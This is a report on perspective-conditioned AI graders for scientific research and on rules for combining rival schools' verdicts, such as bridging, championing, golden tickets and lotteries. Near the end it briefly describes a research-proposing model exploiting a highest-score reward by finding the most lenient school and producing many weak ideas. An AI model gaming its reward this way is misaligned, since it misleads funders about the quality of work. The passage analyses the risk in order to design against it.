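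Training a model from scratch on old text is safer. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a separate model of scientific language for each year from 2013 to 2025, each trained only on text available by the end of that year. The 2013 model is slightly too late for the neural-network test because its training text extends past the 2012 contest. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model with a much earlier cutoff and uses 2,344 historical events to check whether later text leaked into the training data. If the model assigns lower probability to descriptions of events after 1913 than to descriptions of earlier ones, its training data probably contains little later text. A model like this could judge the early arguments about continental drift without having been trained on later text showing that Wegener was right.

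Nobody seems to have published a back-test of a research grader across a change of paradigm. Wen and colleagues' main test was somewhat similar because it used ideas that appeared after the model's training data ended, but it covered about a year and did not compare schools. Old reviews are also hard to find because most conferences kept them private. A developer could instead train one of the later *SciTBERT* models on the reviews that ICLR has made public, then have it grade work from schools that were in the minority at the time.

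As with the forecasts of the 2008 crisis, a fair test would have to include minority schools whose ideas never worked as well as ones that succeeded. Neural networks are a famous example because they succeeded, and a grader that overrated every unpopular method would have been right about them.

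## Graders that judge from a stated perspective

If no standard is neutral between schools, a developer can build a grader that predicts how members of a given school would judge a paper. Such a perspective-conditioned grader can score the same paper high from one school's point of view and low from another's.

### One score for each perspective

An ordinary grader has a single score, s(x), for each paper x. A perspective-conditioned grader has a score s(x, p), where p is a perspective, such as a school or an individual researcher. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes

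chance that p prefers x to y = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x, p) − s(y, p)))

In the earlier example, pooling the labels hid that A's labellers mostly preferred x and B's mostly preferred y. With separate perspectives, training can fit a different score gap for each school, so the scores preserve the disagreement. A funder who can afford only one of the two projects still has to decide which school's score to use, or how to combine them.

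### Jury learning and steerable pluralism

An early version of this idea came from research on online comments, where people often disagree about what is toxic. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. Its model takes the text of a comment, the identity of a rater and the rater's groups, such as race, gender and political affiliation, and predicts the score this rater would give. The model uses the groups to learn about a rater from similar people, and the identity to learn how that rater differs from them.

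A standard model that gives each comment one score was off by an average of 0.90 points when predicting individual ratings of new comments. A model given only the rater's groups was off by 0.81, and the full model by 0.61, so group membership alone accounted for about a third of the improvement. A school of thought might be more informative than a demographic group because shared standards define it, but its members can still disagree a great deal, as TASTE's raters did.

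The standard model's average error was 1.12 points for Black raters and 0.87 for White raters, who were the large majority. There were even fewer Hispanic and Asian raters than Black raters, but the errors for them were only 0.87 and 0.83, so group size alone does not explain the gap. The full model reduced the error for Black raters to 0.65, so their ratings were not simply erratic. Pooling seems to have produced the largest error for Black raters because their ratings differed most from the majority's.

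A developer specifies the makeup of the jury that will classify a comment, such as six conservatives and six liberals. The system draws many such juries from the raters, predicts each juror's score and reports the median jury's verdict. The jury can also vary with the comment, which Gordon and colleagues compare to a conference choosing different reviewers for each paper. When online moderators designed their own juries, 14 per cent of the classifications changed.

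*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls the general idea steerable pluralism. A model has it if, given a question and an attribute, such as a philosophical or political school of thought, it produces a response that faithfully reflects that attribute. The paper contrasts this with distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 80 per cent of a field's experts belonged to paradigm A, a distributional grader would give A's verdict about 80 per cent of the time, whereas a steerable grader would give paradigm B's verdict whenever someone asked for it.

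### Four ways to build the grader

| Method | Labels needed from the school | Risk when the school has few labels |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to judge as a member | None | The model relies on its stock idea of the school |
| Examples from the school's reviewers | A dozen or more | The examples barely change the model's own taste |
| A separate model for the school | Probably thousands | The model learns the quirks of a few members |
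| One model with an input for each rater | Several per rater, with a record of each rater's school | The model fills the gaps with the majority's standards |

*InnoEval* (2026) grades research ideas with a set of prompted reviewers, each with a written background, research preferences, goals and reviewing habits. Each reviewer also has scores for relevant knowledge, and the system hides some search results from those with lower scores. Adding more reviewers improved the evaluations. However, the reviewers represent roles, such as professor or engineer, rather than rival schools of thought.

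The sociology experiments showed that a prompt can make a model favour one paradigm over another, but the same prompt may affect other models differently. In *PeerCheck* (2026), three models reviewed papers as industry experts, professors, PhD students and undergraduates. The role changed each model's scores in a different way, and one model emphasised theoretical concepts in every role. Models told to judge as an alignment theorist might therefore judge from different perspectives.

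Adding examples to the prompt is almost as easy, but on TASTE, examples of past ratings helped one model and hurt another. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists alternatives that train a model to adapt to a group from very little context, such as Group Preference Optimization.

Giving each school its own model keeps the majority's labels out of the minority's grader. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a precedent from 2024, Modular Pluralism, which combines a general model with models for particular communities. The separation is incomplete because the developer builds the minority's grader on a general model that has already learned from text written mostly by the majority.

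A model with an input for each rater uses data more efficiently, but few research datasets contain the information required to train one. The raters in Gordon and colleagues' study each labelled at least 20 comments and answered questions about themselves. Conferences usually hide reviewers' identities and don't ask which school of thought they belong to. A conference could add a short question about reviewers' schools of thought and release the answers under a code number for each reviewer.

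### TIGER

In 2026, researchers began to apply these methods to the taste of individual scientists. *TIGER* uses a separate model for each person. Its developers took 400 real requests for research ideas and had AI models write five ideas for each. Two PhD researchers each rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2, and three AI models scored the same ideas. The developers then trained one grader on each rater's scores for 320 of the requests and tested it on the other 80. The table shows how often the graders ranked two ideas in the same order as the PhD researchers did, excluding ties.

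| Ratings to predict | Grader trained on the same person | Grader trained on the other PhD researcher | Graders trained on AI models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First PhD researcher | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4–67.1% |
| Second PhD researcher | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8–62.0% |

The AI models' scores were a poor substitute for human ratings, although the graders trained on them also read a literature review, so the scores were not the only difference. There is much less evidence that the graders learned what distinguishes one PhD researcher from the other. Each person's own grader was ahead by only 1.9 and 5.3 points, and it probably benefited a little because the developers had used the same 80 requests to choose which version of each grader to keep.

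The developers then used each grader to train a small model to propose ideas. The two PhD researchers each judged 30 pairs of ideas, without knowing which idea in a pair came from the model tailored to them and which came from GPT-4.1. One preferred the tailored idea in 19 pairs and the other in 17. There is about a one in thirteen chance that guessing would favor the tailored ideas in at least 36 of the 60 pairs. Neither researcher judged ideas tailored to the other, so these results don't show whether the tailored ideas suited that researcher in particular or were better in general. Only the AI raters compared ideas tailored to them with ideas tailored to others, and each preferred the ideas tailored to it.

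### Hindsight distillation

Few researchers will rate 2,000 ideas, so Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked each person for only 15 comparisons. Their system scores every proposal from 0 to 3 on generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. To predict which of two proposals a person will prefer, it takes a weighted sum of the differences in these scores and adjusts it using rules that apply only in certain cases. Everyone starts with the same weights and rules, which are meant to represent the field, and the system then adjusts them to fit each person's choices.

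The system is named for how it learns the part that everyone shares. A student model judges a proposal using only information available when its authors could have written it. A teacher model also has the later results, citations and community response, and uses them to diagnose the student's mistakes. It then revises the student's instructions in general terms, for example by requiring more evidence for claims of novelty. The system rejects revisions that reveal what happened to a particular proposal or that fail to improve the student's judgments of other proposals.

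Fan and colleagues tested the system on seven researchers in quantum algorithms, who each judged 10 more pairs of proposals. A prediction counted only if it was right whichever proposal came first, and pairs carried more weight when the researcher was more confident about them.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with the 15 comparisons in its prompt | 0.479 |
| GPT-5.5 with a written profile of the researcher | 0.481 |
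| Best competing method | 0.642 |
| Field-wide model with no personal adjustment | 0.680 |
| Full system | 0.693 |

These 70 judgments come from real researchers, but the sample is small. Personal adjustment added 0.013 to the score, about one pair in 70, so almost all of the success came from the field-wide model. Fan and colleagues also tested 100 simulated researchers, but simulated answers can't show whether the system matches people.

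The best evidence for individual taste comes from two of the seven, who disagreed about five of the ten pairs they both judged. The field-wide model gives everyone the same answer, so it could not be right about both people on any of those five pairs. The full system was right about both on three. The personal adjustment raised one person's total from 4 correct answers to 8 but lowered the other's from 7 to 6. In a separate trial, 20 researchers from several disciplines used the system to explore proposals. When its ranking and that of a prompted GPT-5.5 put forward different proposals and one attracted more engagement, that proposal was the system's choice 68.4 per cent of the time.

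Neither study compares schools. The quantum researchers all work in one specialty. The system could not easily represent a school whose standards are not among the six criteria.

### When the minority has few labels

Fan and colleagues also tried starting from other graders instead of the field-wide model, keeping each person's 15 comparisons the same. The final score fell to 0.644 with Scientific Judge, the citation-based grader, and to 0.583 with a general-purpose one. They conclude that 15 comparisons are too few to fully override the starting grader. For a minority school, that grader will often reflect the majority's taste.

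A simple calculation shows the size of the problem. B's experts give paper P3 a 9, while the pooled average is 5.0. Suppose a grader estimates B's score for papers like P3 by combining B's labels with the pooled average, which it treats as equivalent to 20 labels:

estimated score from B = (9 × number of B's labels + 5 × 20) / (number of B's labels + 20)

The estimate is 5.8 with 5 labels from B, 7.0 with 20, and 8.6 with 180. The 5.8 would appear under B's name although it is much closer to the pooled standard, so a funder might wrongly believe that it represented B's view. Gordon and colleagues similarly warn that borrowing too much from other groups could give developers false confidence.

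Relying on B's labels alone is also risky. If B's experts differ from one another by about 2 points, the average of five labels will typically be off by about 0.9. That is still better than 5.8 in this example, but borrowing would be better if the two schools nearly agreed. In the comment data, the full model did well even for the 424 Hispanic raters in the test, with an average error of 0.57. But those raters had together supplied more than 8,000 labels, far more than a small school of alignment theorists is likely to produce.

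### Caricatures and flattened groups

A model that imitates a group may exaggerate the group's distinctive traits. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured this with surveys of values and personality. They had each of four models answer as 300 people from each country, and calculated how far each country's answers were from the average across countries. They then divided the result by the same figure for real respondents.

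When the prompt named only the country, the differences between countries were 184 to 501 per cent of the human level. When it gave a detailed personal description, they shrank to 14 to 59 per cent. The descriptions may have caused part of that shrinkage, because the researchers drew the personal details without regard to country. The detailed prompts usually matched each country's answers best, even though they erased most of the differences between countries. A grader could similarly come fairly close to each school's scores and still miss most of the disagreement between schools.

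The same check is easy to apply to research. A's experts give P3 a 4 and B's give it a 9. A grader that predicts 2 and 10 exaggerates the gap to 160 per cent of its true size, while one that predicts 6 and 7 shrinks it to 20 per cent. The direction of the gap also needs checking, because Chae and colleagues' measure would not change if two groups swapped places.

The study that comes closest to testing schools of thought is more encouraging. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) used a survey in which more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science had responded to 30 statements about scientific realism, roughly the view that science describes the world as it is. A model impersonated each participant from a description of their background and beliefs. Its average answers differed from the human ones by only a few per cent, but they were slightly less realist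 and much more consistent. A grader that was too consistent in this way would apply a school's doctrine more strictly than its members do.

Training a grader on human labels may not be enough to prevent caricature, even though the labels record what members actually prefer. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that eight models given personas with 26 characteristics kept mainly the most stereotypical ones, and that training models to play personas made this worse in both of the systems it examined. A grader trained to predict real people's scores, rather than to play a persona, might do better.

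### Perspectives written by outsiders

Much of a model's training text about a school of thought may have been written by that school's critics. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, studied the same problem with demographic groups. They asked members of each group to answer questions as themselves and outsiders to answer as if they were members, then compared both sets of answers with those of four models from 2023. On questions about what life is like for a group's members, the models' imitations of people with impaired vision were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers than to the members' in 18 of 24 comparisons. When asked about immigration while imitating a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

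Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because text rarely identifies its author's group, so explicit mentions of a group often come from people outside it. The same is probably true of a label like "positivist", which critics now use more readily than the sociologists they apply it to. A prompt that names the school may therefore produce the critics' version of it.

One reply is that Wang and colleagues found no such effect when models labeled text, for example as toxic, and grading papers is a similar task. But the personas hardly changed the models' answers in those tasks, whereas partisan prompts did change the scores of sociology articles. A better reply is that a developer can avoid naming the school in the prompt. For some groups, Wang and colleagues got more authentic answers by giving the model a personal name typical of the group instead of naming the group itself, although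 this did not remove the problem. A developer could similarly give a grader reviews written by the school's members, or ask those members to write the instruction and correct it after reading the results.

### Who decides which perspectives exist

A grader can judge only from perspectives that somebody has defined. Sorensen and colleagues concede that the choice of attributes may be subjective or arbitrary, and that broad attributes may oversimplify the people they describe. If a developer offers "theorist" and "experimenter" as the two perspectives on alignment, neither fits a researcher who does both or a theorist who rejects MIRI's approach.

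Gordon and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by modelling individual raters. A developer can then group the raters in several ways and see whether the verdict changes, without collecting new labels. But the model still can't represent a school with no raters in the dataset, and someone still has to decide which raters qualify as experts. Admitting every self-declared school would include cranks, while requiring a record of publications in leading journals would bring back the bias that the grader was supposed to avoid. Publishing the list of perspectives and letting researchers propose additions would at least open the choice to challenge.

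### Repeating a school's errors

A grader that imitated the phlogiston chemists would repeat their mistake. Defenders of perspective-conditioned grading can reply that s(x, p) only predicts what a school would think, so a reader who doubts the school can discount the score. If labels were pooled across schools, the same mistake would be harder to trace. But this defence fails if people treat the score as a measure of quality, as a funder in a hurry may well do.

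Developers could also use later evidence to correct the grader, as the teacher model does in hindsight distillation, but correcting a school's mistakes makes the grader less faithful to that school's judgment. For example, if alignment experimenters tend to overrate a certain kind of benchmark, a grader that does not overrate it may be more accurate than they are, but it no longer predicts their judgment. Developers have to choose between accuracy and faithfulness, and state which one the score is meant to reflect. Where schools accept a common test, as Newton's and Descartes's followers did for the shape of the earth, it makes more sense to use the test result than either school's opinion.

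### Testing whether a grader is faithful

Members of a school are the best judges of whether a grader represents them. An evaluator could show them pairs of reviews of the same paper, one by a colleague and one by the grader, and ask which is the colleague's. If they can't tell, they will be right about half the time. The evaluator should first have all the reviews rewritten in the same plain style, much as *TIGER* rewrites ideas before scoring them, because members might otherwise recognise the grader by its prose. Some pairs should contain an outsider's imitation instead of the grader's review. If members detect the outsider's reviews and the grader's equally often, the grader represents the school no better than an outsider does.

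*Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes a precedent in philosophy. Daniel Dennett answered ten questions, and researchers mixed each answer with four by GPT-3, a much older model than today's. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked the real answer 51 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. People with no background in philosophy did little better than guessing, so outsiders would be poor judges of how faithfully a grader represents its stated perspective.

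A grader can write a convincing review and still give the wrong score, so the evaluator should also compare its rankings with those of members whose labels and reviews the developer never used. Accurate scores don't show that the grader follows the members' reasoning, either. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that models with similar accuracy in their decisions could differ greatly in how well they followed an organisation's reasoning.

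The rankings should include enough pairs on which the schools disagree, because otherwise a grader that applied A's standards under B's name could look accurate. If the schools agree on 85 per cent of pairs, as in the earlier example, an evaluator would need about 400 pairs to find 60 disputed ones, and a result of 70 per cent on those would still have a margin of error of about 12 points. The evaluator should also measure how often B's members agree with one another on the same pairs. A grader that agrees with them 70 per cent of the time has done well if they agree with one another 72 per cent of the time, but badly if they do so 95 per cent of the time.

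## Combining several perspectives into one decision

Graders conditioned on different perspectives may favor different papers, but a funder with two grants still has to choose two papers. A conference has to accept or reject each submission, and a training run needs one reward for each idea. Pluralistic evaluation keeps the verdicts of several perspectives and combines them by an explicit rule, so anyone can see how much weight each perspective received.

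InnoEval, TIGER and hindsight distillation are recent methods for grading research that model different reviewers or researchers, but none combines the verdicts of rival schools of thought. Rules for doing this have been used for longer outside AI, on social media and in the funding of startups and research.

### Five rules for four papers

The choice of rule can decide which work gets funded even when nobody disputes the scores. In the earlier example, A has 80 per cent of the experts and B has the rest. A and B respectively score P1 at 8 and 4, P2 at 6 and 5, P3 at 4 and 9, and P4 at 3 and 5.

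| Rule | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | Two papers chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weighted by school size | 7.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 | P1 and P2 |
| Equal-weight mean | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 4.0 | P3 and P1 |
| Highest score from any school | 8 | 6 | 9 | 5 | P3 and P1 |
| One place per school | A's favourite | – | B's favourite | – | P1 and P3 |
| Lowest score from any school | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | P2, then P1 or P3 |

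Three of the rules select the same papers here, but with different scores they could select different ones. If A scored P3 at 1 instead of 4, P3's equal-weight mean would fall to 5.0 and P2 would replace it under that rule, but P3 would keep its grant under the other two. Choosing by the highest score is also called championing, because a paper can win a grant with the support of one enthusiastic school. The result depends on how generously each school marks. If B raised its score for P4 to 8.5, P4 would displace P1. Giving each school one place avoids this problem because it uses only each school's own ranking.

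The lowest score favours work that nobody minds. P2 comes first under this rule although neither school thinks it is the best paper.

The main danger of championing is that any group of cranks could win funding by praising its own work. A fifth paper, P5, gets 1 from both A and B but 10 from its own tiny school, C. Championing ranks P5 first and P3 second, so P1 loses its grant. If the funder uses the lowest score instead, C could drag the other four papers down to P5's level by giving each of them 1. Weighting scores by school size would leave C with little influence, but it would do the same to a tiny school that happened to be right, and the funder couldn't tell from the scores which kind of school C is.

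### Bridging

A funder may want to reward approval from several schools without listing the schools or setting their weights. Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, does something similar through a method called bridging. Users write notes that correct or explain posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. An early version instead accepted a note if at least 84 per cent of its ratings were "helpful", so a large enough camp could get a note accepted on its own.

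Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced this rule. It predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as a sum:

predicted rating = general mood + rater's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The names of the first three terms follow *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). The general mood is raters' overall tendency to approve of notes, and friendliness is how lenient one rater is. Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers that the model works out from which raters approve of which notes. The product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints raises the prediction when their signs match and lowers it when they differ. The decision to publish depends on the note's helpfulness term, which had to reach 0.40 in the original version.

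Suppose the mood is 0.5, every rater's friendliness is 0, and the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. All 90 raters in the +1 camp approve of a note and all 10 in the −1 camp reject it, so the note would pass the 84 per cent rule. But the model can predict every rating exactly by giving the note a viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If all 100 raters approve, the viewpoint has to be 0 and the helpfulness 0.5, which is enough for publication.

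The model also has to estimate the raters' viewpoints, and several explanations often fit the same ratings. Wojcik and colleagues therefore penalise large values of the other terms five times as heavily as large viewpoints. The model then attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can, so a note gets a high helpfulness term only if raters with different viewpoints approve of it.

In a survey of Twitter users, people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the 84 per cent rule reduced agreement by 22 per cent. Wojcik and colleagues used this survey to select their algorithm, which may have inflated the result. In a later survey, with a lower threshold for including notes, the reduction was 26 per cent.

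Bridging may not protect a small school of researchers as well as the example suggests. If zero on the viewpoint scale lies midway between A and B, the helpfulness terms rank P1 to P4 in the same order as the equal-weight mean. But the penalty on raters' viewpoints pulls zero towards the average rater, who is close to A. If zero ended up exactly at the average rater, the terms would rank the papers in the same order as the size-weighted mean, and P3 would lose its grant.

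The original system also ran the model twice. Before the second run, it dropped raters whose early ratings had matched fewer than 66 per cent of the first run's verdicts. Together with a filter on people who wrote poor notes, this removed about half of the raters. Filters that remove careless or malicious users from a social network could also remove a minority school of thought from a research field. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), the current system still filters raters by helpfulness, and each of its models represents viewpoint with a single number. One number may describe the divide between two political parties better than the differences among four schools in a research field.

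Conference reviews would also give the model little data for estimating a reviewer's viewpoint. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, explains that ICLR papers receive three to five reviews and that reviewers get a new alias for each paper. Outsiders therefore can't tell which reviews come from the same person, which the model would need to know.

### Champions in venture capital and research funding

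Venture capitalists often use championing deliberately. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues document in *Catching outliers* that one enthusiastic partner at a major firm can be enough to approve an early-stage investment, while later investments need a majority. In their model, championing is the best rule when a few projects are worth far more than the rest, because rejecting one of those projects means missing a gain much larger than the stake lost on a failure.

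Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, used a startup accelerator's records of more than 7,000 applicants to work out how its investments would have performed under different rules. Consensus rules found better startups on average. Championing gave much more variable results and may be better at finding exceptional successes. The records are also evidence against the lowest-score rule, because almost half of the startups the accelerator eventually chose might never have reached an interview if it had screened applicants by their lowest initial score.

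But champions can be biased. Judges who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or schooling gave scores 8 to 11 per cent higher in the first stage, and their scores predicted success less well. Similarly, a member of B who champions B's work may see a merit that A misses or may just like a familiar approach.

Changing the rule for combining votes may also change how people vote. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) describes a venture firm that began to invest on a single partner's vote because it had missed many successful companies. The paper warns that a new threshold may not have the intended effect. For example, partners may become more cautious once they know that one vote commits the firm.

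Some research funders give each reviewer a golden ticket, a single vote per round that can secure funding for a proposal that the other reviewers would reject. The Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025) describes a Danish programme in which three reviewers rate each anonymous application and each reviewer can cast one such vote. One ticket would let C fund P5 but not fill the whole programme, which C could do under the highest-score rule by giving all of its own papers a 10.

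Some evidence suggests that panels need a counterweight of this kind. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) describes a study of ten years of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, in which individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panels met, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win funding than conventional ones with the same average score, against an overall success rate of about 21 per cent.

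Wang tested whether a lone supporter knows something that the other reviewers miss, and found little evidence in favor of golden tickets. The study took 10,625 papers that ICLR had rejected and compared which ones different rules would have accepted, with each rule allowed to add a tenth as many papers as ICLR had accepted that year. Wang judged the papers by their citation percentile, which ranks each paper's later citations against those of the year's other submissions.

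| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Gain over a random draw (percentile points) |
|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 |
| Most disagreement between reviewers | 1.9 (could be chance) |
| One score far above the others, adjusted for the average | −1.1 (could be chance) |

The highest single score did nearly as well as the average, probably because a paper with one very high score tends to have a high average too. Once Wang adjusted for the average, the highest score had no clear advantage over a random draw.

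This is good evidence against golden tickets for finding papers that will be cited, but much weaker evidence about minority schools of thought, whose work citations may undervalue. Average citations can also hide the rare successes that championing is meant to catch. In addition, Wang had only the reviewers' scores, not their decisions about how to use a scarce vote.

Feliciani (2026) points out in *Wildcard in the review panel* that real votes will take years to evaluate, because few proposals win funding only because a reviewer used a ticket. A reviewer who votes before the panel meets may waste the ticket on a proposal that would have been funded anyway, while one who votes afterwards may lose confidence after hearing the others' objections. Feliciani suggests asking the reviewer to explain in writing why the panel might reject the proposal and why it deserves funding.

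Scientists seem fairly comfortable with disagreement among reviewers. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked biomedical researchers to choose between proposals with different sets of review scores on a nine-point scale. On average, they would accept a mean score 0.1 points worse in exchange for an increase of 1 in the variance, a measure of disagreement. Those who worked closest to a proposal's subject were the most tolerant of disagreement about it.

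### Partial lotteries

A funder that can't confidently rank its best proposals can draw lots among them. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) describes two common designs. Many funders, including the Volkswagen Foundation, set a quality threshold and draw at random from everything above it, so an outstanding proposal can lose to an adequate one. The Swiss National Science Foundation instead accepts proposals clearly above its funding line and draws only among those it can't confidently place above or below the line. Similarly, NERC (2025), Britain's environmental research council, describes a draw among highly competitive proposals just below the top tier.

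Goldberg and colleagues propose a lottery that gives each proposal a range, which could run from its lowest score to its highest. One proposal counts as better than another only if its whole range is above the other's. The method then sets each proposal's chance of funding to maximize the number of truly best proposals the funder can expect to select in the worst case.

If each range runs from one school's score to the other's, no paper from P1 to P4 is clearly better than another, so each would have an even chance of a grant. P4 could win a grant while P3 lost, even though both schools prefer P3. The ranges show how far the schools disagree about each paper, but not which comparisons they agree on. A funder could prevent this by never choosing a paper over one that every school prefers.

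Lotteries can change what gets funded. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, studied an Austrian programme in which a jury picks the fundable proposals without seeing the applicants' names, and a lottery determines which of those are funded. Under the lottery, success depended less on past citations and more on signs of novelty. The British Academy's *'Promising' results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) suggests that a lottery could produce a more ethnically and institutionally diverse group of award-holders.

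Neither result is about schools of thought. A lottery also helps only the proposals that enter it, so if A's members decide which proposals are fundable, B's chances still depend on A's standards.

### Longino on criticism between schools

All of these rules take the schools' scores as fixed. Longino, who proposed the alternative to Kuhn's list of criteria, argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that objectivity comes from criticism between people with different assumptions. Researchers seldom notice an assumption that everyone around them shares, but an outsider may challenge it. She thought a community is objective to the degree that it has recognised places for criticism, changes its beliefs in response, shares some standards for argument, and gives qualified members equal intellectual authority.

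A developer could apply this idea before combining the scores. A's grader would state its objections to P3, B's grader would answer them, and A's grader would then score P3 again. Suppose A's grader had marked P3 down for lacking an experiment, and B's grader explains why the question doesn't need one. If A's score rises from 4 to 6, the size-weighted mean rises from 5.0 to 6.6, and P3 replaces P2 under the same rule. Criticism would also help with P5, because if C's grader could not answer the objections from A's and B's graders, the funder would have a better reason to reject P5 than C's size.

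The evidence on whether discussion improves judgment is mixed. Fitzgerald and Ray found that judges who interviewed founders together and discussed them chose better startups than judges who worked alone. The judges who conferred also focused more on measures of the business, such as revenue, and less on traits they shared with the founders. But the panel meetings at Novo Nordisk seem to have hurt novel proposals. Wang also cites research in which discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between panels. This suggests that members were converging on one another's opinions more than on the merits of the work.

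A defender of Longino could reply that a panel dominated by one school does not give its members equal authority. Funders could record each member's score before and after the discussion to see whether the minority changed its mind or was outvoted.

### False balance and splitting

Equal weights can make a weak position look stronger than it is, a problem known in journalism as false balance. In 2004, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff reported that just over half of the global warming articles they sampled from four leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it. Yet climate scientists overwhelmingly accepted the human contribution. An equal-weight mean could similarly give a discredited school of thought as much influence as a successful one.

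The size of a school of thought is some evidence for its ideas, since researchers may leave a school whose predictions keep failing. But size also depends on who gets jobs and space in journals, as heterodox economists complain. A funder therefore has reason to give a large school more weight than a small one, though not necessarily in proportion to its size.

With equal weights, a school can also gain influence by splitting. If A divided into two schools that both gave A's original scores, A's views would make up two-thirds of the mean, and P2 and P3 would tie for second place at 5.7. If A divided into four schools, each as large as B, the equal-weight mean would match the size-weighted one, and P3 would lose its grant. Under a rule of one place per school, the four parts of A could claim four places for every one of B's.

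If a decision depends only on the highest or only on the lowest score from any school, copying a school's scores doesn't change it. But a few people with extreme tastes could gain influence under either rule by declaring themselves a school. Bridging offers some protection because its model infers viewpoints from the ratings, not from the schools' labels.

### When one model plays every school

A developer may use a single language model to produce every school's scores, asking it to judge first as A and then as B. Any weakness in the model can then affect both scores. Suppose it cannot follow the proof in P3 and takes off 2 points in both roles. A's predicted score falls to 2 and B's to 7, so the equal-weight mean drops from 6.5 to 4.5, and P2 replaces P3. The funder might take the rival schools' agreement as independent confirmation of a flaw in P3, when the same mistake lowered both scores.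 Championing and one place per school would still select P3, because it remains B's favourite.

Staged criticism has the same weakness, because a model that plays both sides may never raise an objection that is missing from its training data. Using several base models would help, as when King and Worthington had one company's model judge another's reviews. But if school A's grader ran on one model and school B's on another, a difference between the models could look like a difference between the schools. It would be safer to run every school on each model and to have human members of each school score a sample of the same papers. If the human schools disagree much more than the simulated ones do, the simulated agreement probably doesn't reflect real agreement between the schools.

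### Choosing a rule for the purpose

When a journal or public body certifies that a finding is sound, approving a false result usually does more harm than missing a true one, so it makes sense to require approval from several schools, either through bridging or by setting a minimum score from each. The requirement should cover only matters that the schools can settle by shared standards, such as whether a proof is valid. If it also covered importance, A could block P3 merely for asking a question that doesn't interest A. Objectors should also have to identify a specific error, because otherwise C could veto everything.

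A funder that makes many grants can accept more failures. It could reserve some places for each established school, let that school's experts fill them by average score, and draw lots to settle near ties. A few golden tickets would give work outside these schools a chance. Keeping the grants small limits the cost of funding a paper like P5. The Austrian grants, for example, run from €50,000 to €175,000, according to Vingre's *Funding high-risk research*.

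Championing is most dangerous as a training reward. A model that proposes research can try thousands of ideas and learn which ones score well. If the reward is the highest score from any school, the model will tend to find the most lenient school and produce many versions of P5. Rewarding the lowest score prevents this but encourages inoffensive ideas like P2. Picking a school at random to score each idea doesn't solve the problem either, because an idea's average reward is then the equal-weight mean of the schools' scores.

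A developer could instead tell the model in advance which school will judge its idea. The model could then learn to propose work like P1 for A and work like P3 for B, and a funder could choose from both.
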